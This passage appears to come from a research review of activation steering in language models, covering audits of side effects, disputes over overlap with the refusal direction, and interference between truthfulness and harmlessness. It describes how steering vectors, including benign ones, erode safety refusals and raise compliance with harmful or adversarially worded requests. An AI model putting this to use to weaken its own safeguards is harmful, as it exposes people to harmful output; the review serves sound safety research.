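Validation also doesn't guarantee that a vector works on every input. Tan and colleagues chose their layers on validation data and still found datasets in which almost half of the inputs moved the wrong way. Torop and colleagues report average scores, which can hide such inputs. Bodin and colleagues count a prompt as switched if any of the strengths they tried worked, so their score of 0.990 may include prompts that needed different strengths. Neither of the last two studies shows that one improved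 vector, added at one strength, moves nearly every input in the intended direction.

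## Audits of what steering changes besides its target

A vector that moves its target behaviour the right way on every input may also change other behaviours. *Steering Externalities* (2026) reports that adding vectors made from harmless examples, such as compliance with ordinary requests and answers in JSON (a data format), weakened refusal. Adding these vectors also shifted the activations of harmful prompts towards those of harmless ones.

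Researchers usually look for side effects of steering on a few chosen benchmarks. An audit measures many behaviours, including ones that nobody expected to change. If a direction represented a single behaviour, and the model's behaviours were separate from one another, steering along that direction should barely change most of those measurements.

### Measuring 67 behaviours at once

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affects the others in Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B. The behaviours range from using analogies and documenting code to empathy and strictness about refusing. For each behaviour, they computed a steering direction as the difference in means over about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and one suppressing it, and scaled it to length one. They counted a direction's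 side effects only if it reliably changed the behaviour it was meant to change. This left 52 directions on each Gemma model and 47 on Qwen.

For each direction, the audit used five evenly spaced strengths within the widest range at which the model still wrote coherent text. At each strength, the model wrote four replies to each of 96 prompts. The prompts came in six sets of 16: ambiguous requests, coding, questions about a document, emotional support, creative writing and borderline-harmful requests. Across 67 directions, this produced about 128,000 replies per model. A separate model, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, usually from 1 to 4.

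Suppose that steering towards conciseness at strengths −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 gives average empathy scores of 2.4, 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 on one prompt. The slope is −0.1 per unit of strength. Averaging such slopes over all the prompts gives M_ij, the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j. Because the range of usable strengths differs between directions, Ong and colleagues multiply by its width, w_i:

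Δ_ij = w_i M_ij

The range in the example is 4 wide, so steering across all of it lowers empathy by 0.4 points. The cross-effect matrix contains all of these numbers, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one.

After a correction for testing thousands of pairs, 33% to 50% of the pairs showed a significant effect, depending on the model, or roughly 22 to 33 side effects per steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, but some were much larger. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (its tendency to volunteer suggestions) by 1.09 points.

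A single pattern accounts for about 64% of the variance in each matrix. Each steered behaviour has one number for how much it makes the model elaborate, each measured behaviour has one for how much it responds to elaboration, and the predicted side effect is their product. Elaboration here ranges from terse answers to answers with more examples, background and suggestions.

The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the part of each score that reply length could predict, so a judge that favours long replies is not a good explanation for it. Overlapping definitions of the behaviours are not a good explanation either, because the largest pattern in unsteered replies accounted for at most 10% of the variance. For about half of the significant effects, most of the effect came from something other than elaboration.

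This is hard to reconcile with a separate direction for each behaviour, though the matrix alone can't show where the separation fails. The steering vectors might all share an "elaborate" component, or they might be quite different but have similar effects in later layers.

The judge's scores are also less reliable than the size of the experiment suggests. They closely matched those of a second judge model from another family. But one of the researchers, without seeing the judge's scores, also rated 15 of the behaviours by correcting ratings that a language model had drafted. Agreement between these ratings and the judge's scores reached the preset threshold for only four behaviours.

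### Effects that change sign when source and target swap places

On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours where steering towards each one significantly changed the other, 18 to 26% had effects of opposite signs. Nearly all of these reversals also appeared when Ong and colleagues randomly split the prompts in half and checked each half separately.

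No symmetric measure of similarity can correctly predict how two vectors affect each other when the two effects have opposite signs. The cosine between vectors A and B equals the cosine between B and A, so a forecast based on it must be the same for A's effect on B as for B's effect on A, and one of the two forecasts will have the wrong sign. The same holds for any other measure that ignores the order of the vectors.

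This rules out similarity as a complete account of side effects, but the effects could still be linear. Suppose that adding A's steering vector moves the activation by (1, 0) and adding B's moves it by (0, 1). Later layers read A with the weights (1, −1) and B with the weights (1, 1). Steering A then raises both readings by 1, while steering B raises B's reading by 1 and lowers A's by 1. Every step is linear, and the reversal arises only because the vector that causes a behaviour differs from the weights that read it. Garg and colleagues' "cat" and "happy" features differed in the same way.

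Reversals are also not the main reason cosine similarity did badly. In about three-quarters of the pairs that were significant both ways, the two effects had the same sign, so a symmetric measure could in principle have predicted both signs. Yet on behaviours held out from the fit, raw cosine explained 6% of the variance on Gemma-3-4B, 1% on Gemma-3-12B and 19% on Qwen. The best of several adjusted versions reached 23%, but a different version was best on Qwen than on the Gemma models, and choosing between them required the matrix they were supposed to predict.

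### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues built a forecaster that treats causing and reading a behaviour separately. They fitted a linear probe r_j for each behaviour on ordinary, unsteered replies. From the same replies, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the activation at a later layer from the activation at the layer where steering happens. The forecast is

M̂_ij = (W v_i) · r_j

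where v_i is the steering vector. In words, it estimates what the added vector will have become a few layers later, then checks how much of that the probe for behaviour j would pick up.

On behaviours that the researchers could probe reliably, the rank correlation between forecast and measured effects was 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for raw cosine. This is a real improvement, but it falls well short of the 0.79 to 0.91 that a perfect forecaster could have reached given the measurement noise. Among the tenth of forecasts that predicted the largest effects, 68 to 78% had the right sign, whereas always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50 to 58% of the time. Raw cosine did nearly as well as the forecaster, at 66 to 75%, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of the models. Knowing which behaviours usually change a lot was a better way to find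 the largest side effects, but it requires earlier steering experiments.

A result from the appendix bears more directly on linearity. Ong and colleagues replaced the ordinary probes with weights fitted to the side effects of other steering vectors. They then steered with a vector left out of the fit, measured how the activations changed, and applied the new weights to that change. The rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects was 0.65 to 0.70, compared with 0.33 for the ordinary probes on Gemma-3-4B. So a weighted sum of activation changes can predict side effects fairly well, but not with the weights that detect a behaviour in ordinary text.

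### The dispute over overlap with the refusal direction

An obvious quick safety check before deploying a steering vector is to compute its cosine similarity with the refusal direction. The reversals described above don't show whether this check works. It only has to predict the vector's effect on refusal, so it could work even if cosine similarity doesn't predict how steering refusal changes other behavior.

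Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, found that steering works remarkably well. They built nine vectors for each of six models from multiple-choice questions, as Tan and colleagues had done. The vectors targeted behaviours including sycophancy, openness, a survival instinct and opposition to LGBTQ rights. They then measured what share of harmful requests each model answered at different steering strengths. One test used the requests as written, and two others added different kinds of text intended to get around refusal.

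Steering vectors that pointed along the refusal direction made models answer fewer harmful requests, and vectors that pointed against it made them answer more. With one kind of adversarial wording, the cosine between a vector and the refusal direction explained 85 to 91% of the variance in the vectors' safety effects in five models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. The relation still appeared in Qwen2.5-3B in other tests, where the cosine explained 66% of the variance for requests as written and 88% with the other adversarial wording. In the test that gave 2%, steering changed the model's answers by only 1.4 percentage points on average, which left little variance to explain. That can't be the full reason, because steering changed Llama-2-7B's answers almost as little on requests as written, and the cosine still explained 90% of the variance.

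Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between overlap with the refusal direction and strength of refusal. The correlations on their three models were −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11. The confidence intervals include zero and reach at most 0.19, so the data rule out a useful positive relation but not a weak one.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors in each correlation | 9 | 46 to 51 |
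| Behaviours | Mostly attitudes and traits | Mostly working habits, such as giving examples, plus some safety behaviours |
| Models | Llama-2-7B, Gemma-7B, Qwen2.5 with 3, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters | Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B |
| Test prompts | Harmful requests, with and without adversarial wording | Six sets of prompts, one of them borderline-harmful |
| Outcome | Share of harmful requests answered | Judge's score for strictness about refusing |
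| Correlation with cosine on Qwen2.5-7B | −0.92 to −0.96 (more overlap, fewer harmful answers) | −0.11 (more overlap, slightly less refusal) |

Both groups steered Qwen2.5-7B, though at different layers, so their disagreement can't come from a difference between model families. The prompts seem a likelier cause. Five of the six prompt sets that Ong and colleagues used give a model little reason to refuse, and they averaged over all six. They acknowledge that their prompts do not test resistance to adversarial wording.

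The outcome measure is also broader than refusal, because the judge gave a high strictness score to replies that declined, redirected the user or added heavy caveats. A vector that makes a model more elaborate might add caveats without making it refuse anything. On Qwen, the elaboration pattern accounted for much of the effect on safety scores.

The refusal directions may also differ. Li and colleagues selected theirs using Arditi and colleagues' procedure. Ong and colleagues appear to have used their own steering vector for strictness as their refusal direction, since each correlation includes one fewer vector than they had validated.

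However, the correlation of −0.93 comes from only nine vectors. Even if they are independent, its 95% confidence interval is roughly −0.70 to −0.99. Li and colleagues also describe their cosines as falling into two groups, one aligned with refusal and one opposed to it. A line through two clusters can explain most of the variance even if cosine predicts nothing within either cluster. Ong and colleagues' larger and more varied set is a harder test of whether the check works for an arbitrary new vector.

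Researchers could decide between these explanations by testing both sets of vectors on the same models, layers and harmful requests, with the same refusal direction. If the correlation appeared for both sets, the original difference in results would have come from the tests. If it appeared only for Li and colleagues' nine vectors, the correlation would have come from their choice of behaviours. Reporting results separately for each set of prompts would show whether the correlation depends on adversarial wording.

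### Removing the refusal component

Even a strong correlation would not show that the overlap causes the harm. To test this, Li and colleagues removed each steering vector's component along the refusal direction before adding the vector to the model. Unlike directional ablation, this does not remove the refusal component from the model's own activations. The safety effect shrank by only 11 to 25% on average, depending on the model. It should have disappeared if the overlap were responsible for all of it.

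The cosine can explain about 90% of the variance even if removing the overlap reduces the effect by about a fifth. Suppose that each vector has a component along the refusal direction and a second component, with four times the influence, along some unknown direction, and that the two always rise and fall together. The refusal component would then predict the total effect perfectly while causing only a fifth of it.

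Li and colleagues suggest two other reasons why the harm persists. Refusal may depend on several directions, as Wollschläger and colleagues argued, or later layers may turn what is left of the vector into a new change along the refusal direction. One could test the second possibility by measuring the activations in later layers and blocking any change along the refusal direction there. If the harm remained, it would have to arise in some other way.

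The two research groups therefore disagree more about prediction than about practice. Ong and colleagues argue that a low cosine with the refusal direction is not evidence that a vector is safe. When Li and colleagues reduced that cosine to zero, the vectors still did most of their damage, which supports this view.

### Reducing over-refusal

In the audits so far, refusal changed by accident. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied steering intended to reduce over-refusal. They distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity means that it still refuses harmful requests, and robust specificity means that it still refuses them when someone adds adversarial wording.

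The comparison covered five methods on four models with up to 8 billion parameters. All the methods took account of genuinely harmful requests, either by including examples of correct refusals or by removing the overlap with a separate direction for true refusal. Most methods made the models answer more harmless requests, and the models largely kept their general abilities. Safety on plainly worded harmful requests usually changed little, but it fell by 10 percentage points for the worst combination of method and model.

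With adversarial wording, safety fell in all 20 combinations, by 5 to 30 points. The largest drops were in Llama-3.1-8B, which scored only 55% without steering and lost 19 to 30 points under the five methods. Goyal and Daumé describe this as a drop of 35 to 55%, which is relative to the unsteered score.

Part of the contrast comes from how the steering strength was chosen. The chosen strength was the one that best separated harmless from plainly worded harmful requests, a criterion that favoured control specificity but not robustness. A careful developer might choose the strength the same way, which makes the result more relevant to practice.

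Partial orthogonalisation, which removes the overlap with true refusal, reduced robustness less than a plain difference in means did on every model. The drop was 25 points instead of 28 on Llama-3.1-8B, and 12 instead of 16 on Qwen2.5-7B. The methods also differ in that one ablates a direction and the other adds a vector. Still, the pattern matches Li and colleagues' finding that removing the overlap with refusal reduces the problem somewhat but leaves most of it.

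Goyal and Daumé use activations to explain the losses. In a two-dimensional projection, harmful requests disguised by adversarial wording lay much closer to harmless requests than plainly worded harmful ones did. Steering that increases compliance with harmless requests therefore also affects the disguised harmful ones. A two-dimensional projection of a space with thousands of dimensions is limited evidence, but the mechanism is plausible and does not require curved structure. Suppose a model refuses when a score exceeds 1. A plain harmful request scores 5, a disguised one scores 1.5, and steering subtracts 1 from every score. The model still refuses the first request, now at 4, but answers the second, now at 0.5.

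The same arithmetic would explain why Li and colleagues usually saw much larger effects with adversarial wording. It also means an audit without such wording can miss a shift in refusal even when the shift is the same size for every request.

### Random directions

Ong and colleagues also ran the usual control, steering with a random direction at 7.5 times the calibrated strength. Judged scores moved by about 0.007 points, while the median significant side effect was around 30 times as large. If this holds generally, the effects in the matrix depend on the particular directions and not just on the steering strength.

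The control, however, covered only six cells of the experiment and one random seed. Its result is an average, in which changes on different prompts can cancel out. Like the rest of the experiment, it used no adversarial wording.

*The Rogue Scalpel* (Korznikov and colleagues, 2025) reached a more alarming conclusion, stated in its subtitle, that activation steering compromises the safety of language models. According to *STR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Korznikov and colleagues found that steering with benign features from a sparse autoencoder can weaken safeguards. This is compatible with the tiny effect of a random direction, because an autoencoder learns its features from the model's own activations. A random direction mostly points where later layers don't respond strongly, but a feature can point where they do, even if it concerns a harmless topic.

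Earlier results also suggest that the effects of random controls vary between models. Winninger's random ablations doubled one small model's compliance with harmful requests but did not change it in two larger models. Testing many random vectors of the same length as the real steering vectors on harmful requests would give a firmer answer. The test would be most useful if it counted how many requests switch from refusal to compliance and how many switch the other way.

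### Can a low-rank correction remove the harm?

Li and Kasneci (2026), who also worked on the cosine result, looked for a better direction to remove from steering vectors in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*. For each vector, they used optimisation to find a direction whose removal would keep the unsteered model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, preserve the vector's intended effect and avoid new refusals of harmless requests. After removing that direction, they scaled the vector back to its original length.

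The tests covered vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness under seven conditions, three of them with kinds of adversarial wording not used in the search. The table shows the average rate of harmful answers.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original steering vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Vector without its refusal component | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
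| Vector without the learned direction | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

The corrected vectors kept an average of 88% of the intended effect on Qwen2.5-14B and slightly strengthened it on the other two models. New refusals of harmless requests were rare. This shows that the intended effect does not require the loss of safety.

Li and Kasneci go further and conclude that the harm comes from a separable component of the steering vector. They also tried removing two, four and eight directions at once and found no overall benefit, which they take as a sign that one direction captures the harmful part. But for a single steering vector, the number of directions makes no difference in principle. The part that a larger subspace removes is itself a vector, and removing that vector's direction alone gives the same result. For example, removing the first two coordinates of (1, 2, 2) leaves (0, 0, 2), and so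 does removing the single direction of (1, 2, 0). The small differences between one, two, four and eight directions must therefore come from how well the search worked, and they don't show how many dimensions the model uses for safety.

"Removing a component" from a steering vector can also add an effect that the original lacked. Suppose that the second of two coordinates drives refusal and the steering vector is (1, 0), which has no effect on refusal. Removing the direction (0.6, −0.8) leaves (0.64, 0.48), and scaling this back to length one gives (0.8, 0.6). The corrected vector pushes towards refusal, although the original contained nothing harmful to remove. In general, the procedure can produce any direction less than 90 degrees from the original vector. The rates for the two Qwen models fell below those of the unsteered models, which suggests that the search added protection as well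 as removing harm.

Reversing the steering vector tests linearity more directly. If the safety effect were proportional to strength, a vector that made a model safer at +1.5 would make it less safe at −1.5. Yet on Qwen2.5-7B, under one kind of adversarial wording, the corrected vectors lowered the rate of harmful answers by 14.9 points at +1.5 and by 30.6 points at −1.5. On Llama-3.1-8B, under another kind of wording, the original vectors raised the rate by 29.9 points at +1.5 and by 23.6 points at −1.5. Because the rate moved in the same direction at both strengths in each case, something in the later layers must respond non-linearly.

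A smaller experiment better supports a linear account. The directions learned for different behaviours had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another. On Qwen2.5-7B, Li and Kasneci averaged the three learned directions and removed the average from a sycophancy vector that had not been used to learn them. The original vector raised the rate of harmful answers by 10.6 points, and the corrected one raised it by 4.7. The fixed direction thus removed more than half of the increase, as a shared linear component would predict. But this was one vector on one model, and a direction learned specifically for that vector did much better, bringing the rate 5.5 points below the unsteered model's.

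### Replacing part of the model

Yu and colleagues reduced the harm by changing the model instead of the vector. They replaced one multilayer perceptron with a transcoder, a network that imitates the layer's computation using a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. They trained the transcoder while steering it with a temporary vector, so that steering would strengthen the target behaviour but preserve the original model's responses to harmful requests. They also trained it to behave like the original layer when steering was off. They then froze the transcoder and used it with three existing steering methods, each computing its own vector.

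The target was corrigibility, measured by the model's preference between two answers. One of the methods optimises a vector for the target alone. On safety datasets not used in training, Gemma-3-4B steered this way gave harmful answers to 42.5% of requests. With the transcoder, the rate was 14.4%, close to the unsteered model's 11.4%. The rate fell from 35.0% to 12.9% on Gemma-3-12B, and from 20.4% to 15.4% on Llama-3.1-8B. For a method that already included a safety objective, the improvement on Llama was too small to distinguish from zero.

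Some of the apparent gains in corrigibility came from installing the transcoder, not from steering. On Gemma-3-12B, installing it raised the score from 73.2% to 78.2%, and steering then raised the score to 84.1%. On Gemma-3-4B, steering added only about one point with the transcoder in place, compared with 2.6 points on the original model. This weaker effect on corrigibility may account for some of the reduction in harm in the 4B model, but probably not most of it.

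This success is weak evidence about whether the original side effect was linear. Yu and colleagues trained a new layer to respond differently to steering, so its good results need not reflect any separation in the old layer. Steering the Gemma transcoders isn't fully linear either, because any feature that steering would push below zero stays at zero, so the change depends on the input. The trained transcoder also differs from the original layer in both its sparse features and its safety training, and either could explain the improvement. Testing a transcoder trained only to imitate the original layer would separate these two explanations. If it reduced the harm without any safety data, that would be evidence that the original layer mixes features that a sparser set of directions can separate.

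## When changing honesty changes harmlessness, and the reverse

If a model had one direction for honesty and an independent one for harmlessness, developers could adjust either without affecting the other. Experiments that changed one and measured the other have mostly found interference, though it isn't always harmful. The source of the interference determines what it implies for the linear account.

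A model may use some of the same components for honesty and harmlessness, so changing those components affects both. The tests for the two may also overlap. If an honesty test includes questions that a cautious model doesn't fully answer, removing the caution changes the score even if the model is otherwise just as honest. Honesty and harmlessness may also conflict on some requests, because an accurate answer would help someone do harm. A more precise intervention could change one behaviour without the other, and a better test could measure them separately, but neither would resolve a conflict between the goals.

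### Removing refusal lowers TruthfulQA scores

Arditi and colleagues tested 13 models on six general benchmarks before and after removing the refusal direction. Most scores on five of the benchmarks barely changed, but every model scored lower on TruthfulQA. The drops ranged from 1.0 point in Llama-2 70B to 5.9 points in Yi 6B, and Llama-3 70B fell from 61.8 to 59.5. Noise could explain some of the individual drops, but it is unlikely to have lowered all 13 scores.

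The models don't seem to have lost knowledge, since their scores on other factual tests held up. Arditi and colleagues point instead to the questions. Some fall into categories such as misinformation, stereotypes and conspiracies, which are close to topics that models refuse to discuss. One question is why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The unmodified Llama-3 8B rejected the premise. With the refusal direction removed, the model answered that there was no definitive proof, but then listed reasons why governments might hide the truth.

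Scores for each category would test this explanation, but the paper gives only totals. If a quarter of the questions were sensitive and accounted for the whole loss, Llama-3 70B would have lost about 9 points on those questions and Yi 6B almost 24.

The ordinary model also answered the UFO question, so the modification changed how firmly the model contradicted the user rather than whether it refused. Lim and colleagues found that subtracting an abstention direction, built partly from questions with false premises, also weakened safety refusals. Challenging a premise and declining a request may therefore rely on some of the same components. If so, the overlapping questions would reveal a shared component rather than provide an alternative explanation. But a model's truthfulness can't depend only on what is shared, because the modified Llama-3 70B still explained that the Earth is round when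 asked for "irrefutable evidence" that it is flat.

Ablating the directions that Wollschläger and colleagues found by optimisation lowered TruthfulQA scores by 40% less on average than ablating the difference in means, and by between 10% and 61% less in individual models. In Qwen2.5-14B, ablating the difference in means lowered the score from 70.8 to 63.3, while ablating the optimised direction lowered it only to 67.9. Both kinds of direction were equally good at stopping refusals on average, so refusal can be removed without the full drop in score. The remaining drop of 1.8 to 4.4 points may also be avoidable, because the search penalised changes in replies to harmless instructions generally and was not designed to preserve truthfulness in particular.

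### Steering towards truth can weaken refusal

In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-8B with two existing methods for making models more truthful, inference-time intervention and TruthX (which uses an autoencoder to learn a truthful direction). Both methods made the model comply with more harmful requests.

One test of whether a single direction would do the same used a small add-on that could change the model's activations along only one direction. The add-on was trained to make the model answer TruthfulQA questions wrongly, then applied in reverse. At a strength of 2, this raised accuracy on held-out questions from 14.4% to 15.6%, and compliance with harmful requests from 0.8% to 2.2%. At a strength of 5, accuracy reached 26.1% and harmful compliance 74.8%. Mild steering therefore had little effect on either truthfulness or safety.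 Most of the safety loss came between strengths of 2 and 4, which looks more like a threshold than a steady trade-off between the two goals.

The add-on may also have damaged the model at high strength. Some of the harmful replies in the appendix begin with garbled contractions such as "I'm'd". Testing a random direction of the same strength would have shown how much refusal such damage removes by itself, but the paper reports no such control. The accuracy figures are also hard to interpret, because elsewhere the paper reports scores of 34.8% and 52.8% for the unmodified model on the benchmark's two standard measures.

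### Do the same attention heads serve both?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the trade-off to attention heads that promote both false answers and refusals. To find them, they disabled one head at a time and measured how much less likely the model became to give each of two answers:

C = (fall in log-probability of the wrong answer) − (fall in log-probability of the right answer)

If disabling a head lowers the first log-probability by 0.5 and the second by 0.1, then C = 0.4, and the head supports the wrong answer. They ran the same comparison on harmful requests, with a refusal and a harmful reply as the two answers, and report a "notable overlap" between the heads that supported false answers and those that supported refusal. The reversed add-on weakened both groups of heads.

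The choice of prompts probably exaggerates the overlap. They looked for refusal heads using 157 harmful requests on which the reversed add-on had already broken refusal. Where the model still refused, its refusal might have depended on other heads. Both searches also used multiple-choice prompts, so a head that helps the model pick a letter could have a large influence in both, whatever the subject. Without the number of heads in each group, we can't compare the overlap with what we'd expect by chance.

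They also disabled the 20 leading heads in the overlap and strengthened heads that did not support refusal. The model then complied with harmful requests more often. This confirms that the altered heads affect refusal, but not that they explain the trade-off. Disabling refusal heads outside the overlap might have had the same effect, and the researchers did not check whether the model became more truthful. *From Trait Vectors to Circuits* (2026) similarly warns that steering may work through a different circuit from the one the model naturally uses.

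The explanation also conflicts with the TruthfulQA results. If refusal and false answers came from the same heads, weakening refusal should tend to make a model more truthful. But when Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-3 8B, its TruthfulQA score fell from 51.7 to 48.3. Both results can be correct, because the interventions differ, and the audit of 67 behaviours found many pairs whose effects on each other had opposite signs. Still, shared heads alone can't explain both results.

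### Protecting refusal during training

Even a head that serves both behaviours may write them along different directions. The remedy that Mahmoud and colleagues propose relies on this. They used a sparse autoencoder to find refusal features in the shared heads, discarded those that also responded to false answers, and fine-tuned the model while protecting the subspace spanned by the rest. At each training step, they removed the part of the update that lay in that subspace:

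g' = g − Pg

Here g is the proposed update and Pg is its component in the refusal subspace. The formula applies directional ablation to training updates, removing several directions at once.

The method was tested by fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on commonsense questions, with and without harmful examples mixed in. LoRA, the standard method in the table, trains a small set of added weights.

| Fine-tuning | Average accuracy on seven tasks | Harmful compliance | TruthfulQA, one correct answer |
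|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 0.8% | 34.8% |
| LoRA | 76.4% | 2.9% | 33.2% |
| With refusal features protected | 75.1% | 0.6% | 36.5% |
| LoRA, 10% harmful examples | 75.4% | 55.2% | 34.0% |
| With refusal features protected, 10% harmful examples | 73.6% | 4.0% | 37.8% |

Protecting randomly chosen features instead left harmful compliance at 40% when the training data included harmful examples, so the choice of features mattered. This is good evidence that a linear subspace can hold much of what training would otherwise erode. The paper overstates its improvement over full fine-tuning. It reports a gain of about 19 points in average accuracy, but the seven scores it lists for full fine-tuning average 68.7%, not 56.2%, so the gain is about 6 points.

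The remedy was tested on ordinary fine-tuning, not on the steering that had caused the trade-off. Fine-tuning on commonsense questions made the model slightly less truthful and slightly less safe, so the two goals were not in conflict in this test. Protecting the refusal features improved both. Safety can therefore improve without making a model less truthful, but the test doesn't show whether the method would preserve refusal in a model steered strongly towards truth.

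### Steering against hallucination can strengthen refusal

*Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (Tang, Murillo and colleagues, 2026) found interference that mostly improved safety. The study used persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits, for hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). In preventative steering, developers add the vector for an unwanted trait while fine-tuning the model on data that would teach it that trait, then remove the vector before using the model. Because the vector already supplies the trait during fine-tuning, the weights change less to produce it.

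The table shows the results of raising the steering strength from 0 to 3. Fine-tuning without steering produced trait scores of 89 to 100%.

| Model | Harmful compliance, hallucination steering | Final hallucination score | Harmful compliance, sycophancy steering | Final sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61% → 22% | 95% | 8% → 12% | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% → 4% | 77% | 20% → 14% | 60% |
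| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% → 6% | 70% | 48% → 48% | 76% |

Hallucination steering reduced harmful compliance by 39 to 85 points, much more than it reduced hallucination. Most of the drop in harmful compliance came at steering strengths of 1.25 or less, when the models still scored above 96% for hallucination. On Llama, sycophancy steering removed most of the sycophancy but hardly changed refusal. The size of a vector's effect on its target trait therefore poorly predicts the size of its side effect.

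The improvements are relative to models that fine-tuning had probably made less safe. Without steering, models trained on the hallucination data complied with far more harmful requests than those trained on the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering may have mostly counteracted this damage. They did not measure harmful compliance in the original chat models, so we can't tell whether steering made a model safer than it was before fine-tuning. They also didn't try adding a random vector during training, which would have tested whether the protection depended on the hallucination direction.

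On the unsafe requests from XSTest, compliance levelled off at around 25 to 30% for Qwen2.5-7B and 37 to 43% for Qwen2.5-14B, although it approached zero on the other two benchmarks. Whether sycophancy steering raised compliance also depended on the benchmark. For Qwen2.5-14B, compliance stayed level on HarmBench, the benchmark in the table, but rose from 42 to 59% on XSTest. For Llama, it rose on HarmBench and fell slightly on XSTest. Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise.

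### Which safety behaviours move together

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) used five steering methods to remove refusal, reduce hallucination or reduce bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and measured the side effects across 18 datasets. The table gives the typical size of each side effect in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square so that large changes count for more. The percentage in brackets is the share of the squared change that was harmful.

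| Behaviour measured | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | target | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) |
| Hallucination | 3.2 (72%) | target | 2.2 (52%) |
| Bias | 2.8 (88%) | 2.9 (83%) | target |
| Social behaviour, including sycophancy | 12.9 (99%) | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 (30%) | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 (92%) | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) |
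| Reasoning | 0.9 (93%) | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) |

Removing refusal changed the models' social behaviour and moral judgement most and left their reasoning unchanged. The models became more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations. The judge model's definition of sycophancy includes "even slight dishonesty" that reinforces a user's existing views, so by this measure honesty and harmlessness both fell.

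Removing refusal mostly improved epistemic integrity, which combines a two-choice version of TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model subtly changes the user's opinion when asked to rephrase it. This seems to contradict the TruthfulQA drops, but the combined score doesn't show how much each test contributed. A less cautious model might do better at rephrasing opinions without softening them even if it does worse on TruthfulQA, and a single honesty score would hide that difference.

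The small effect of hallucination steering on refusal is weak evidence that the two are separate, because the steering often barely changed hallucination itself. In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues also rejected any intervention that changed replies to harmless instructions too much. When they dropped that limit and steered only on prompts that resembled the target data, the best scores on Llama's hallucination validation set rose from 49% to 66%. In this setting, hallucination steering made Llama partly comply with harmful requests, and made it more biased and worse at moral judgement. As in the experiments on steering towards truth, refusal weakened only under stronger steering.

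The averages probably also understate the side effects of removing refusal, because three of the five methods they include barely changed refusal. Those three never got models to answer more than 7% of harmful validation prompts, while the other two got them to answer 54 to 80%.

Side effects varied a lot between models. The largest exceeded 10 points on Llama but were about 5 points on Qwen and Gemma. Removing refusal severely worsened bias and moral judgement on Llama but barely changed them on Qwen. Hallucination steering shifted Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

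Two methods could also reach the same goal with different side effects. On Llama, contrastive activation addition and a method based on principal components reduced unsupported factual claims by similar amounts, but contrastive activation addition made the model less faithful to a supplied text, while the other method made it more faithful. So at least some of the interference comes from the choice of vector and how it is applied, rather than from the goal. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition is the underlying cause, but their experiments don't test this.

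### Honesty as answering or as holding back

Some of the apparent conflict depends on what researchers count as honesty. Mahmoud and colleagues define truthfulness as giving correct answers while minimising "unnecessary suppression of information". An unnecessary refusal then counts against truthfulness even though it contains nothing false, so some conflict with refusal is part of the definition.

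In one example, the ordinary model declined to answer an offensively worded question about race and crime. The version labelled truthful gave crime rates for six groups and attributed them to the FBI. Four of the six rates have the digits 444 before the decimal point, which suggests that the model made them up. The intervention made the model more willing to answer, but probably not more truthful.

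Harmlessness does conflict with being informative when someone asks for accurate instructions for causing harm. But a model that openly declines is still honest in the everyday sense. To show that honesty itself conflicts with harmlessness, researchers would need cases in which the only safe reply is false or misleading, and these benchmarks mostly don't test such cases.

Other researchers treat admitting ignorance as part of honesty. One of the hallucination tests in *SteeringSafety* requires the model to abstain when a passage doesn't contain the answer. Lim and colleagues found a link between abstention and refusal, which suggests that this kind of honesty could strengthen refusal. The hallucination steering results are consistent with this, although recovery from harmful fine-tuning may explain them just as well.

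Steering can also weaken refusal when its target has nothing to do with honesty. In *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026), a vector for conciseness increased harmful compliance. Short answers do not obviously conflict with safe ones, so weaker refusal under truthfulness steering is not enough to show that truthfulness and safety conflict.

A more direct test would use two honesty vectors on the same model. Researchers could build one from harmless questions with known answers, and the other from harmless questions where the honest reply is to admit ignorance. They would then add each vector at several strengths and measure refusal on harmful requests, with random vectors for comparison. If the first vector weakened refusal and the second strengthened it, the sign of the interference would depend on the kind of honesty used. If both weakened refusal more than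 random vectors did, shared components would be a better explanation, since the questions used to build the vectors would involve no conflict with safety.

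## Reading truth, deception and harm with linear probes

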